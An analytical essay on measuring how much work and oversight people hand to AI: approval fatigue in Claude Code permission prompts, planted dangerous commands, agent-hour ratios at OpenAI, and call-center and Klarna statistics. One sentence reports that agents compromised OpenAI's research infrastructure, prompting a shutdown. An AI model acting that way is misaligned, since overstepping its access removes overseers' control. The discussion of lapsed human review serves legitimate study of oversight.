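Anthropic's account assumes that new users were supervising Claude when they approved its actions. They may instead have been approving most requests without much scrutiny, in which case they gave up little oversight when they stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* supports this second reading. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The later figure of 97% is also consistent with this reading.

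A high acceptance rate is compatible with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Responses to harmful requests are a better measure of whether people are looking. To test this, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with people getting tired of reading them.

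The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval. But even if real users caught several times as many such commands as the testers' 13.6%, they could still miss half. The programmer Simon Willison, who has doubts about other parts of Anthropic's safety case, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behavior.

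The rival reading is therefore probably right about individual commands. It fits plans less well, since users reject 39% of them. That contrast matches the division of decisions in the June study, where people pay attention to what Claude is going to do but approve most of the steps with little scrutiny. Anthropic may be right that experienced users supervise actively, but those users had little supervision of individual commands to give up.

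On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks actions and blocks the risky ones. About 25% of interactive sessions had already been starting in a mode that bypasses permission checks. For users who had kept the old default, the change abruptly removed routine approvals, but it may have made little difference to how much they controlled if they were barely reading the requests. Auto-approve rates from before and after the change do not measure the same thing, because users can now stop approving actions without having come to trust Claude more.

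### Fewer interventions by Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic has tracked its own employees for longer than its customers. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) compares 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The average number of human turns (messages from the person) fell by a third. The longest run of actions without human input more than doubled, even though the tasks became harder. The February 2026 study extends this record with interventions per session, and *When AI builds itself* adds success rates.

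| Measure, Anthropic staff only | Period | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human turns per transcript | February to August 2025 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | February to August 2025 | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human interventions per session | August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Success on the most open-ended tasks | November 2025 to May 2026 | about 26% | 76% |

All of these changes point toward less human involvement per session, but they can't be combined into one long decline because either the definitions or the samples must differ. In August 2025, there were 4.1 human turns per transcript but 5.4 interventions per session. If an intervention were simply a kind of human turn, there could not be more interventions than turns in the same sessions. It is therefore not meaningful to report a 47% fall from 6.2 to 3.3, or a 60% fall from compounding the two separate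 declines.

Anthropic counts a session as successful if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. The other 24% of open-ended sessions therefore include both failures and jobs that went well after a person stepped in. The success rate doesn't show how often people stepped in, and it covers only one category of task. But Anthropic also reports that, over a year, its staff have steadily become less likely to correct, redirect or take over from Claude. This is better evidence of a gradual decline than combining the published figures, which measure different things.

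The total number of interventions may not have fallen. It would be unchanged if an engineer ran 1.64 times as many sessions in December as in August (1.64 × 3.3 = 5.4), which is quite possible. Interventions also vary in size, since one may be the word "continue" and another may follow an hour of reading.

Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey shows how much human work can remain outside the transcripts. The 132 engineers and researchers who responded used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. They described working back and forth with Claude and checking the results, especially when the stakes were high. Claude was taking 21 actions in a row at the time, yet most respondents would hand over little work without checking it.

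The wording of the answers makes the survey hard to use as a baseline. Some people may have taken "fully delegate" to mean with no checking, and others to mean with a quick look. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the matching question about the year ahead has five answer bands, starting at 0–20%. If the question about the present used the same bands, people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who could delegate almost a fifth of their work. The survey also predates large improvements in the models. A newer survey of roughly 9,700 Claude users, covered in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, can't serve as an update because its question was about what AI could do, not what people would hand over.

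### Sessions and users outside the averages

A Claude model made the classifications, so its errors could affect all of the results on decisions. Anthropic checked its labels for the type of work against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labeled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can share a bias. When Anthropic checked a different classifier by hand for the February study, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. If the decision classifier has the same tendency, people made less than 70% of the planning decisions.

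User growth can hide changes in behavior. Suppose veterans auto-approve 40% of their sessions and newcomers 20%, and each group accounts for half of all sessions, so the overall rate is 30%. If new users then double the number of sessions, veterans account for only a quarter of them and the overall rate falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. Anthropic cites rapid user growth as one reason most turn lengths stayed so stable.

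All of Anthropic's data come from its own products, and people may work differently with other agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent dataset of sessions from public projects by Baumann and colleagues, shows that in most sessions the agent writes either all of the code or none of it. If decisions are distributed as unevenly, few sessions will resemble the 70% and 20% averages. Only about 60% of the code that agents produced survived into the versions users saved, so a good deal of selection happens after the agent has finished.

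*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines these sessions with others into a dataset of 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Researchers could run a decision classifier on them month by month and have people check its answers, which privacy rules make difficult with Anthropic's own data. The developers in such datasets chose to make their logs public, so they may not be typical either.

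The most serious gap in the June study is probably that Anthropic excluded non-interactive sessions, in which a program starts Claude Code or a user gives it a single prompt without a conversation, as well as sessions run through other companies' code editors. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. People make few decisions while such a job is running, although somebody had to set it up, so the averages very likely overstate the human share of decisions across all uses of Claude Code.

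The exclusion could even reverse the measured trend. For example, a team might have 100 interactive sessions a week. People make 50% of the planning decisions in the 40 sessions for routine updates and 80% in the 60 sessions for new features, for an overall average of 68%. The team then sets up a program that starts Claude every night to do the updates. The 40 routine sessions drop out of the sample and the average rises to 80%, although people make fewer decisions than before.

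## Agent hours and human hours in OpenAI's research organization

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents partly by how long the agents run. Running time can include jobs that nobody watches, which Anthropic left out of its study of decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that before June, the agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor.

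### How OpenAI counts an agent workday

The ratio converts the total running time of all agents into eight-hour agent workdays and compares that with the number of days people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. That is about one agent running day and night for every researcher, or three running at once during office hours.

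Running several agents at once raises the total agent hours without lengthening anyone's day. One agent running for eight hours adds one agent workday, while four agents running for four hours each add two in half the time. Agents can also start helpers, called subagents, which count toward the ratio, according to eWeek. One agent and three subagents working for two hours add a full agent workday. A researcher might also give three agents the same problem and keep the best answer, which triples the agent time spent on one result.

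A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI, published on November 18, updates some of the figures. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This is much rarer among Codex users in general. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that a little over 10% managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. A peak may last only a few minutes, so neither figure measures the average number of agents running.

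The ratio is also an average over people who use agents in very different amounts. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the 90th percentile was above $7,000. If nine people in a group of ten each ran one agent for an eight-hour workday and the tenth ran 22 agents for the same eight hours, the group's ratio would be 3.1.

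### Why the ratio is not a division of labor

If r is the ratio of agent hours to human hours, the human share of all hours is 1 / (1 + r), which is 24% when r is 3.1. This share can fall a long way while people work exactly as much as before, as the first three rows of the table show. The 3.1 to 1 ratio compares hours, so it doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research.

| Human hours a day | Agent hours a day | Ratio | Human share of all hours |
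|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 8 | 25 | 3.1 | 24% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 50% |

In the last row, by contrast, human work has fallen by half, but the ratio is the same as for a full day in which people and agents each work eight hours. Measuring the remaining labor requires looking at the human hours themselves.

OpenAI roughly estimates how its researchers divide their hours by tallying their contributions to each research area in workweeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the tally for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. New hires and staff who moved from other areas both contributed to the increase. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy for where effort went, not a full count of time worked.

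### What an hour of agent time is worth

An agent can write more code in an hour than a person writes in a week, or it can spend the hour waiting for another program to finish. OpenAI's researchers have increasingly used agents to monitor training runs. If waiting counts as running, an agent that checks on a run every few minutes overnight adds more than a workday to the total while doing very little. Better agents can also lower the ratio of agent hours to human hours. A new model that did the same work in half the time would cut it from 3.1 to about 1.6.

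A survey in the November report allows a crude estimate of what the agents contribute. The median respondent, out of 101, would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If that is the most they would give up, six people with agents are about as useful to them as ten without, so the agents add about two-thirds of a person's work to each researcher. According to The Rundown AI, the same report found that agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. Two-thirds divided by 5.7 is about 0.12, so an hour of agent time is worth about seven minutes of a researcher's time.

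That number is rough because it comes from a hypothetical question. Losing four people out of ten may also reduce a team's output by less than 40%, especially if its members compete for the same computing power. If so, the agents are worth less than seven minutes an hour. Still, the researchers who use these agents every day appear to value an agent workday far less than a colleague's.

Research output hasn't clearly kept up with agent use. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) read the November charts as showing that researchers' use of agents had grown by about 900% since July while experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Experiments may have become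 larger or better chosen, which a count would not show. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

### How often people still step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. The agent itself may have run for twenty minutes or two days on a task in this group.

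The figure covers only successful tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, so it leaves out failures, which may have taken people more time. It also doesn't measure how long the interventions took, so it is evidence that researchers kept steering, but not of how many hours they spent on it.

The November report counts successes without any intervention, which is closer to a measure of work that people no longer do.

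| Estimated human time for the task | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take a person six hours, or 600 hours in all. At October's rate, agents complete 35 of them alone, which saves 210 hours minus the time people spend checking the results. The other 65 include failures and tasks where a person helped the agent. If people need half the usual time to finish or redo those, 195 hours of human work remain, about a third of the original. If they have to start from scratch, 390 hours remain, or 65%. To narrow this range, OpenAI would need to record how long people spend intervening.

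OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so these percentages don't extend the September series. It also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In OpenAI's data from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, EconoTimes reports. If researchers went from an equal split of these two kinds of task to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 66% without any improvement in the agents.

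Some of the improvement is probably real, since success rates rose in both groups and Anthropic's staff also came to intervene less often. But some may come from researchers learning what to delegate, which doesn't necessarily mean fewer people are needed. A researcher who stops giving agents the tasks they fail at has to do that work alone, and it no longer appears in the statistics.

### Who does the planning

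OpenAI also classified its agents' text by type of work, using a scheme from the research organization Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January most of the text was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text.

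This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but it is weak evidence for that statement. OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and planning needs far fewer of them than coding. An agent could decide to abandon a line of research in one sentence and then write 5,000 lines of code for the next one. Even if agents made every important decision, planning might be only a small part of what they wrote. Anthropic's method of counting decisions in Claude Code avoids this problem, although it has others.

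Interviews in the November report are more informative. According to The Rundown AI's summary, researchers criticized the agents' judgment. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's models, they said people had come up with them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. People may therefore already be losing some of the work that the token count attributes to them, though a few interviews can't show how much.

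### Fewer questions for colleagues

The clearest sign in OpenAI's data that agents have replaced some human work comes from requests for technical help rather than from the agent sessions. Researchers used to ask other teams for help when an experiment wouldn't run. The number of new questions per day in one of OpenAI's main internal technical support channels fell during 2026. Attendance also dropped at the office hours that several teams held for the same purpose, and one team stopped holding them.

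Colleagues spent time answering those questions, and a log of the researcher's own session would not include that time. If an agent fixes the problem instead, it saves the colleague's time as well as the researcher's. Agents produced more text classified as technical help while the questions declined, which is consistent with agents replacing some of the help from colleagues. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another support channel staffed by people.

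Other causes are possible. Researchers may have started messaging colleagues privately, or the infrastructure may have become more reliable. Counting questions can also overstate the time saved, as case coverage does, because agents presumably take over the easy questions first.

The saved time also stayed within the company, because the team that ended its office hours did so to concentrate on other improvements to its systems. The researchers' workflow now takes less human labor, but OpenAI's payroll may not have changed.

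### Passing a ratio of one

The date when agent workdays first outnumbered human workdays depends on how long an agent workday is. OpenAI defines it as eight hours, a normal working day for a person, which puts the date in June. Agents can run around the clock, so one could just as well define their workday as 24 hours. For the same work, the August ratio would then be 1.03 instead of 3.1, and agents would have caught up with people in August instead of June.

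Agent use had also been growing for months before June. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. A quantity growing this fast will eventually pass any fixed level, and a ratio of one is no more significant for the researchers' own workload than 0.9 or 1.1.

Steady growth can explain the published figures. If the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays was exactly 1 at the start of June and 3.1 in mid-August, it grew by an average of 57% a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 7.7 by mid-October. The November report's figure of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher would mean that growth had slowed, if both figures count days the same way. But if OpenAI averaged over all seven days of the week while people worked five, 5.7 would correspond to about 8 agent workdays per human workday,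 and growth would have continued at about the same pace.

Spending rose faster. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September and about four times the August level. OpenAI attributes such increases partly to a shift toward more expensive models, so a jump in spending does not necessarily mean a jump in agent hours, let alone fewer human hours.

A step change could still have occurred between the published dates. The September figures would also fit a ratio that edged past 1 in June, stayed near 1.1 through July and then jumped to 3. OpenAI's data do show one abrupt change, in a different series. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts,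 fell sharply. A step change in the agent ratio would have to be similarly abrupt on a daily chart, and the new level would have to persist.

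## A call center where AI suggests and people answer

When an AI system only drafts replies, a firm can measure adherence, meaning how often people follow the AI's recommendations. The AI completes no cases for the firm to count, and it has no working day to compare with people's, as OpenAI's agents do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) tracked adherence among the support staff of a company that sells business software. It also tested what the staff could do when the AI stopped working.

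Most of the 5,172 people in the data worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small American businesses by chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The AI tool showed possible replies and links to technical documents to the staff member but not the customer, and the staff member could use, edit or ignore them. The tool dates from 2020–2021 and relied on GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to how often people would follow a current model.

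### What the staggered rollout shows

Staff got the tool only after a three-hour online training session, and just two people taught these sessions. The company also capped the number of users. To avoid disrupting service, managers sent members of the same team to different sessions, so people doing the same job in the same office started using the tool months apart. The share of the average team with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

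This allows a comparison known as difference-in-differences. Suppose Ana gets the tool in November and her colleague Ben gets it in January. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 to 2.4 resolved issues an hour, and Ben goes from 2.0 to 2.1. Ben's extra 0.1 is an estimate of what Ana would have gained anyway from experience or an easier season, which leaves 0.3 for the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for everyone at once with an equation of the form

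issues per hour = person + month + experience + β × (has the tool)

where β is the effect of the tool. A simpler comparison would have misled them. Staff with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour and staff who never got it resolved 1.7, but the future users were already at 2.0 before they started. The equation puts the gain at 0.30 issues an hour, or 15%. In their 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put it at 14%.

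Managers chose who got the tool first, so the estimate would be too high if they favored people who were about to improve. A check based on when each person's team first got the tool gave a larger gain. The tool clearly helped, but the 15% estimate is imprecise. Other versions of the method, which let the effect differ between early and late starters, give gains from 0.22 to 0.58 issues an hour, or roughly 11% to 29%.

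Newcomers gained the most from the tool. Staff in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour with it, while those with more than a year's experience showed no detectable gain and a slight decline in quality. Staff with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as staff with more than six months' experience who did not.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours. In the formula for the retained labor share, F is 1 because every case still goes to a person, and M is 0.88, so 88% of the labor remains before counting upkeep. One manager told them that some contact centers already have skilled staff review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which counts as upkeep. But customers' requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, which probably saved supervisors some time that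 the 12% doesn't include.

### How often staff followed the suggestions

The tool's supplier counted a suggestion as followed if the staff member copied it or typed something very similar, so someone who would have written the same greeting anyway counts as following the AI. The adherence rate also excludes messages for which the tool offered nothing, and 30–40% of chats normally had no suggestions. The AI's part in everything the staff wrote was therefore smaller than the adherence rate implies.

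On average, staff followed 38% of suggestions, and the middle half of the monthly figures lay between 23% and 50%. Staff with more than a year's experience began at 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Both rates rose, and the experienced staff caught up within five months.

The third of staff who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month followed fewer than 20% of them at the start, and their adherence rose by more than half by the fifth month. Some of that increase is expected, because a group chosen for an unusually low month will tend to be closer to average later. But the same effect should have lowered adherence in the most adherent third, which stayed just above 50%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that adherence rose among the same individuals over time, so the increase did not come only from skeptics quitting.

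A person's productivity jumped in their first month with the tool, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level, while adherence rose gradually for months. The company's average productivity would still have risen gradually, as with auto-approve in Claude Code, because people started at different times.

### Why adherence might rise

Suppose a team receives 200 suggestions a day and its adherence rises from 30% to 40%. The rise could mean that staff are learning which suggestions to use, that the suggestions are getting better, or that staff are checking them less.

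| | Useful suggestions | Poor suggestions | Useful ones followed | Poor ones followed | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 30% |
| Staff learn to tell them apart | 100 | 100 | 75 | 5 | 40% |
| The suggestions improve | 150 | 50 | 75 | 5 | 40% |
| Staff check less | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40% |

To find out which of these happened, the firm would have to rate a random sample of suggestions every month. The sample would need to include suggestions that staff ignored, because the result is 75 useful and 5 poor replies whether staff learned or the suggestions improved. The firm could also keep one group on an old version of the model, or plant a few bad suggestions in a training exercise, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its permission requests.

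Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who started late, on a newer version of the model, gained about as much in their first month as early starters had, even though the supplier updated the model as often as once a month. Better suggestions were therefore probably not the main cause, but the evidence is partial because it measures productivity, not adherence. Better suggestions may matter more elsewhere. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fed the choices of Airbnb support staff, and their reasons, back into the model within weeks. Adoption rose by 4.5% in the pilot as the suggestions became more helpful.

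The behavior of the most skilled staff is the best reason to suspect that people were checking the tool's suggestions less. Their adherence to the suggestions rose as fast as everyone else's, although the tool did not make them more productive and slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that they may have begun to accept adequate replies instead of writing better ones. That would also harm the tool in the long run, because it is trained on top performers' chats.

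Most staff seem to have benefited from following the suggestions. Productivity rose 10% among the fifth of staff who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. But people may follow suggestions more when the suggestions suit them, so the difference doesn't prove that following more would help everybody.

### When the AI stopped working

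The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours at a time. On September 10, 2020, an engineer crashed it with a load test, and the share of chats without suggestions rose to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the supplier's incident reports to find the largest outages, then compared the length of chats during those outages with the length of chats before the staff had the tool.

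Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that staff's chats during AI outages were 15–25% shorter than before adoption. This suggests that staff had not only been copying the AI's suggestions, because then their speed should have dropped back to its old level, or below it if they had forgotten how to work alone. Staff who had followed many suggestions in their first month were much faster during outages, while those who had followed few showed no improvement.

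Counting how often workers use AI can't measure whether they could do the work without it. Two people may have identical usage records, each following half of the suggestions they see. When the tool fails, one keeps working at the same speed because she has learned what to ask, while the other gets stuck. Only the first knows enough to take over the work from the AI or to review the substance of its replies.

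The evidence for lasting skill is weaker than the headline suggests. In the first six weeks after adoption, chats during outages were less than 2 minutes shorter on average. They were about 7 minutes shorter over the next four weeks, but only about 3 minutes shorter over the three weeks after that. Chats were around 4 minutes shorter when the tool was working, and it's hard to see why people would be faster without it, unless the outages happened to fall during easier chats. Chats in the outage comparison had also been getting shorter before adoption, by about 2 minutes over ten weeks, so some of the later gain may have come from the same trend.

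Still, the staff as a whole did not become slower than they had been before the tool, as they would have if they had rapidly lost skill. Whether they solved as many problems is unknown, because the company recorded that only by month. The method also requires a record of each person's work before AI, which firms will not have for people who have never worked without it.

A classroom experiment suggests that how much people retain of what they learn with AI depends on how they use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. They then tested everyone without AI, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores, and the gain lasted for students who used it as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. In the call center,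 the people who relied on the AI most seem to have learned most. But they had to choose each suggestion and saw how the customer responded, which is closer to tutoring than to having an essay written.

### Newer experiments with AI drafts

Adherence also rose with a newer model at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment there with 5,940 support staff who had less than a year's experience. For four weeks in January and February 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. They could send the draft with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

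Staff sent an unedited draft in 17.1% of chats and an edited one in 4.4%. Use rose over the four weeks because staff sent more drafts unedited, while editing stayed about level. Like a pull request merged unchanged, an unedited draft doesn't show whether anyone read it closely, so the added use provides less evidence of human judgment than edited drafts would.

These percentages are not comparable with the 38% at the software company. If a staff member follows one of five suggestions in a chat, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would record 20% adherence, but Ni and colleagues would count the whole chat as one in which the staff member used AI.

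Ni and colleagues also recorded whether the AI's diagnosis matched the issue that the staff member entered at the end of the chat. This provides some of the data needed to distinguish learning from less checking.

| Staff, by earlier customer ratings | Used the draft when the diagnosis matched | Used it when the diagnosis did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

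They conclude that staff did not accept drafts indiscriminately. That's true, but the gaps are small, and staff were almost as likely to use a draft whose diagnosis appeared wrong as one whose diagnosis appeared right. Some of the mismatches may be chats in which the customer's problem turned out to be something else. If the gap widened from week to week, staff would be learning to tell good drafts from bad ones. If use rose and the gap stayed the same or shrank, they would more likely be checking drafts less.

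As at the software company, the best staff did not benefit. The highest-rated fifth received lower ratings once they had the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same issue. They also took longer to return to each customer, so Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

The assistant saved very little labor. Access to it shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about 6 seconds, and using it did not reduce the time staff spent typing. If labor fell in proportion to chat length, about 99% of it remained, even though AI drafted part of the conversation in a fifth of the chats. The assistant helped only with the opening, and staff often had to wait for sellers or other systems to approve a solution. The experiment is nearly three years old, so it didn't measure how staff treat drafts from late-2026 models.

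### What headcount and case coverage miss

A person answered all of these chats at both companies, so case coverage was zero throughout. Headcount would not show a change in who decides either, just as the insurer's payroll would stay the same if its handlers only clicked "confirm". If a team went from following 30% of the AI's suggestions to following 60%, only adherence, of these measures, would change. Like Anthropic's count of decisions, adherence gives trivial and important choices the same weight.

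Firms can also use records of what staff accept to automate cases later. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a company that trained an AI system on how its support staff had handled suggestions, then let the system complete some cases alone. Active staff time per customer was 105 seconds, compared with 125 under an older setup with a chatbot and scripted steps. Similarly, in August 2024 Alibaba had some staff supervise an AI system that answered customers itself, as AI now does at Klarna and Salesforce. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for this system at the time. A chart of case coverage would show a sudden rise from zero on the day such a system starts, even if staff had been leaving more of the decisions to AI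 for months.

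## Klarna and Salesforce, where AI answers customers directly

Klarna and Salesforce let AI reply to customers without a staff member reading the answer first. Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, and Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. Klarna reports its AI's output as an equivalent number of full-time staff, while Salesforce reports the share of conversations its AI resolves. Oddly, Klarna's staff equivalent rose while its reported volume fell, and Salesforce's resolution rate dropped after the company said it had cut its support staff by almost half.

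### The work of 700 people

Klarna's assistant, built with OpenAI, held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, early in 2024. According to the press release reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats that month and did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time support staff. By mid-2025 Klarna reported about 1.3 million conversations a month and work equivalent to that of 800 people. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, raised the staff figure to 853 on that year's third-quarter earnings call (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna's (2026) financial highlights for the third quarter of 2026 list customers, sales and losses, but no newer staff equivalent.

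A full-time equivalent expresses an amount of work as a number of full-time jobs. For an AI assistant, the calculation has the form

**staff equivalent = conversations × minutes a person would have spent on each / minutes a full-time person works**

The second term is an estimate, because no person handled those conversations. Assuming a 160-hour working month, we can infer it from Klarna's figures.

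| | Conversations a month | Staff equivalent | Implied human minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, early 2024 | 2.3 million | 700 | 2.9 |
| Mid-2025 | 1.3 million | 800 | 5.9 |

Volume fell by 43% and the staff equivalent rose by 14%, so Klarna must have valued each conversation at about twice as much human time as before. The assistant may have taken on longer problems, or Klarna may have changed what it counts. For example, if the first month's figure included chats in which a customer said hello and asked for a person, and the later figure did not, the volume would fall without any change in the work. The first month's volume may also have been high because it came soon after Christmas, when many shoppers return things. Without Klarna's formula, readers can't tell how much each of these contributed.

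The first-month estimate of 700 people looks low next to another number in the same release. Customers used to need 11 minutes to settle a matter, compared with less than two with the assistant. If each chat had taken 11 minutes of a staff member's attention, 2.3 million chats would have required more than 2,600 people. An estimate of 700 is still possible, because the 11 minutes may include waiting and support staff often handle several chats at once. But the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the people the assistant replaces.

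Klarna's case coverage, by contrast, hardly seems to have changed. In May 2025 a spokesperson told CX Dive that the AI handled two-thirds of all inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had reduced repeat issues by 25%. These may be the first month's results restated, because the release from early 2024 reported the same 25% and a cut from 11 minutes to two, which is 82%. If the figures are current, coverage reached two-thirds within a month of the launch and then stayed there for over a year.

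### Staff equivalents and actual staff

A staff equivalent is easy to mistake for a number of jobs lost. In 2024, Klarna announced that its AI was doing as much work as 700 customer service employees, not that 700 people had left. Salesforce (2026) got both the year and the meaning wrong when it wrote that Klarna had made headlines in 2023 for replacing 700 customer service employees with AI.

The equivalent can grow without anyone leaving, because a company has more customers. Klarna's active customers increased by 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to 114 million. If customers asked for help as often as before, the AI could take on about a third more work while the support staff stayed the same size.

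Klarna expected to need fewer people. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant had changed how the company hired, which disadvantaged anyone who wasn't an engineer. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, a short news summary and not a strong source, reports that customer service staff fell from 3,000 to 2,300. The difference is exactly the number of employees whose work the assistant was said to do, which suggests that someone simply subtracted that number from the staff total.

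Any such total depends on who employs the staff. Many companies buy customer service from outside contractors, as the software company in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues may have done with its staff in the Philippines. These companies can cut contract staff without laying off any of their own employees. Companies also end contracts and hire their own staff, and they then report more employees even if people do no more work than before. A headcount for Klarna would therefore be comparable with 700 or 853 only if it included its contractors' staff.

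The same problem affects Klarna's return to human staff in May 2025. Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to speak with a person, and Klarna began hiring for what he called an "Uber type" workforce. If this means people choose when to work, as Uber drivers do, a headcount will overstate their labor. For example, 200 people who each work eight hours a week work the same total hours as 40 full-time employees.

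Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs. She said customers complained of generic answers and the company had lost staff who knew it well. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction. Both accounts can be right if the AI handled simple questions well but customers with unusual problems had trouble reaching someone who could help. Klarna kept the assistant, added people alongside it, and continued to report a rising staff equivalent for the assistant's work.

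Some of the added labor may have come from outside the customer service department. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, mentions reports that Klarna had employees from marketing, engineering and legal answer the phone. Their hours would not appear in a count of support staff.

Klarna's costs give some idea of the net effect. Siemiatkowski said the AI had saved $60 million, yet customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. Both can be true because the saving is relative to what Klarna thinks it would have spent without AI. Klarna also had 32% more active customers, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. That is far less than two-thirds coverage would suggest, although these costs include operations as well as support, and AI itself costs money.

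### Salesforce's changing resolution rate

Salesforce put Agentforce, its AI agent, on its customer help site in October 2024. It began with about 10% of the site's traffic and had 126 conversations in the first week. Salesforce has since published a resolution rate at most of its milestones.

| Date | Conversations so far | Resolved without a person |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 500,000 | more than 84% |
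| July 2025 | 1 million | 84% |
| Around fall 2025 | 1.7 million | about 76% |
| January 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |
| June 2026 | 4.3 million | 70% |
| Late 2026 | over 5 million | more than 63% |

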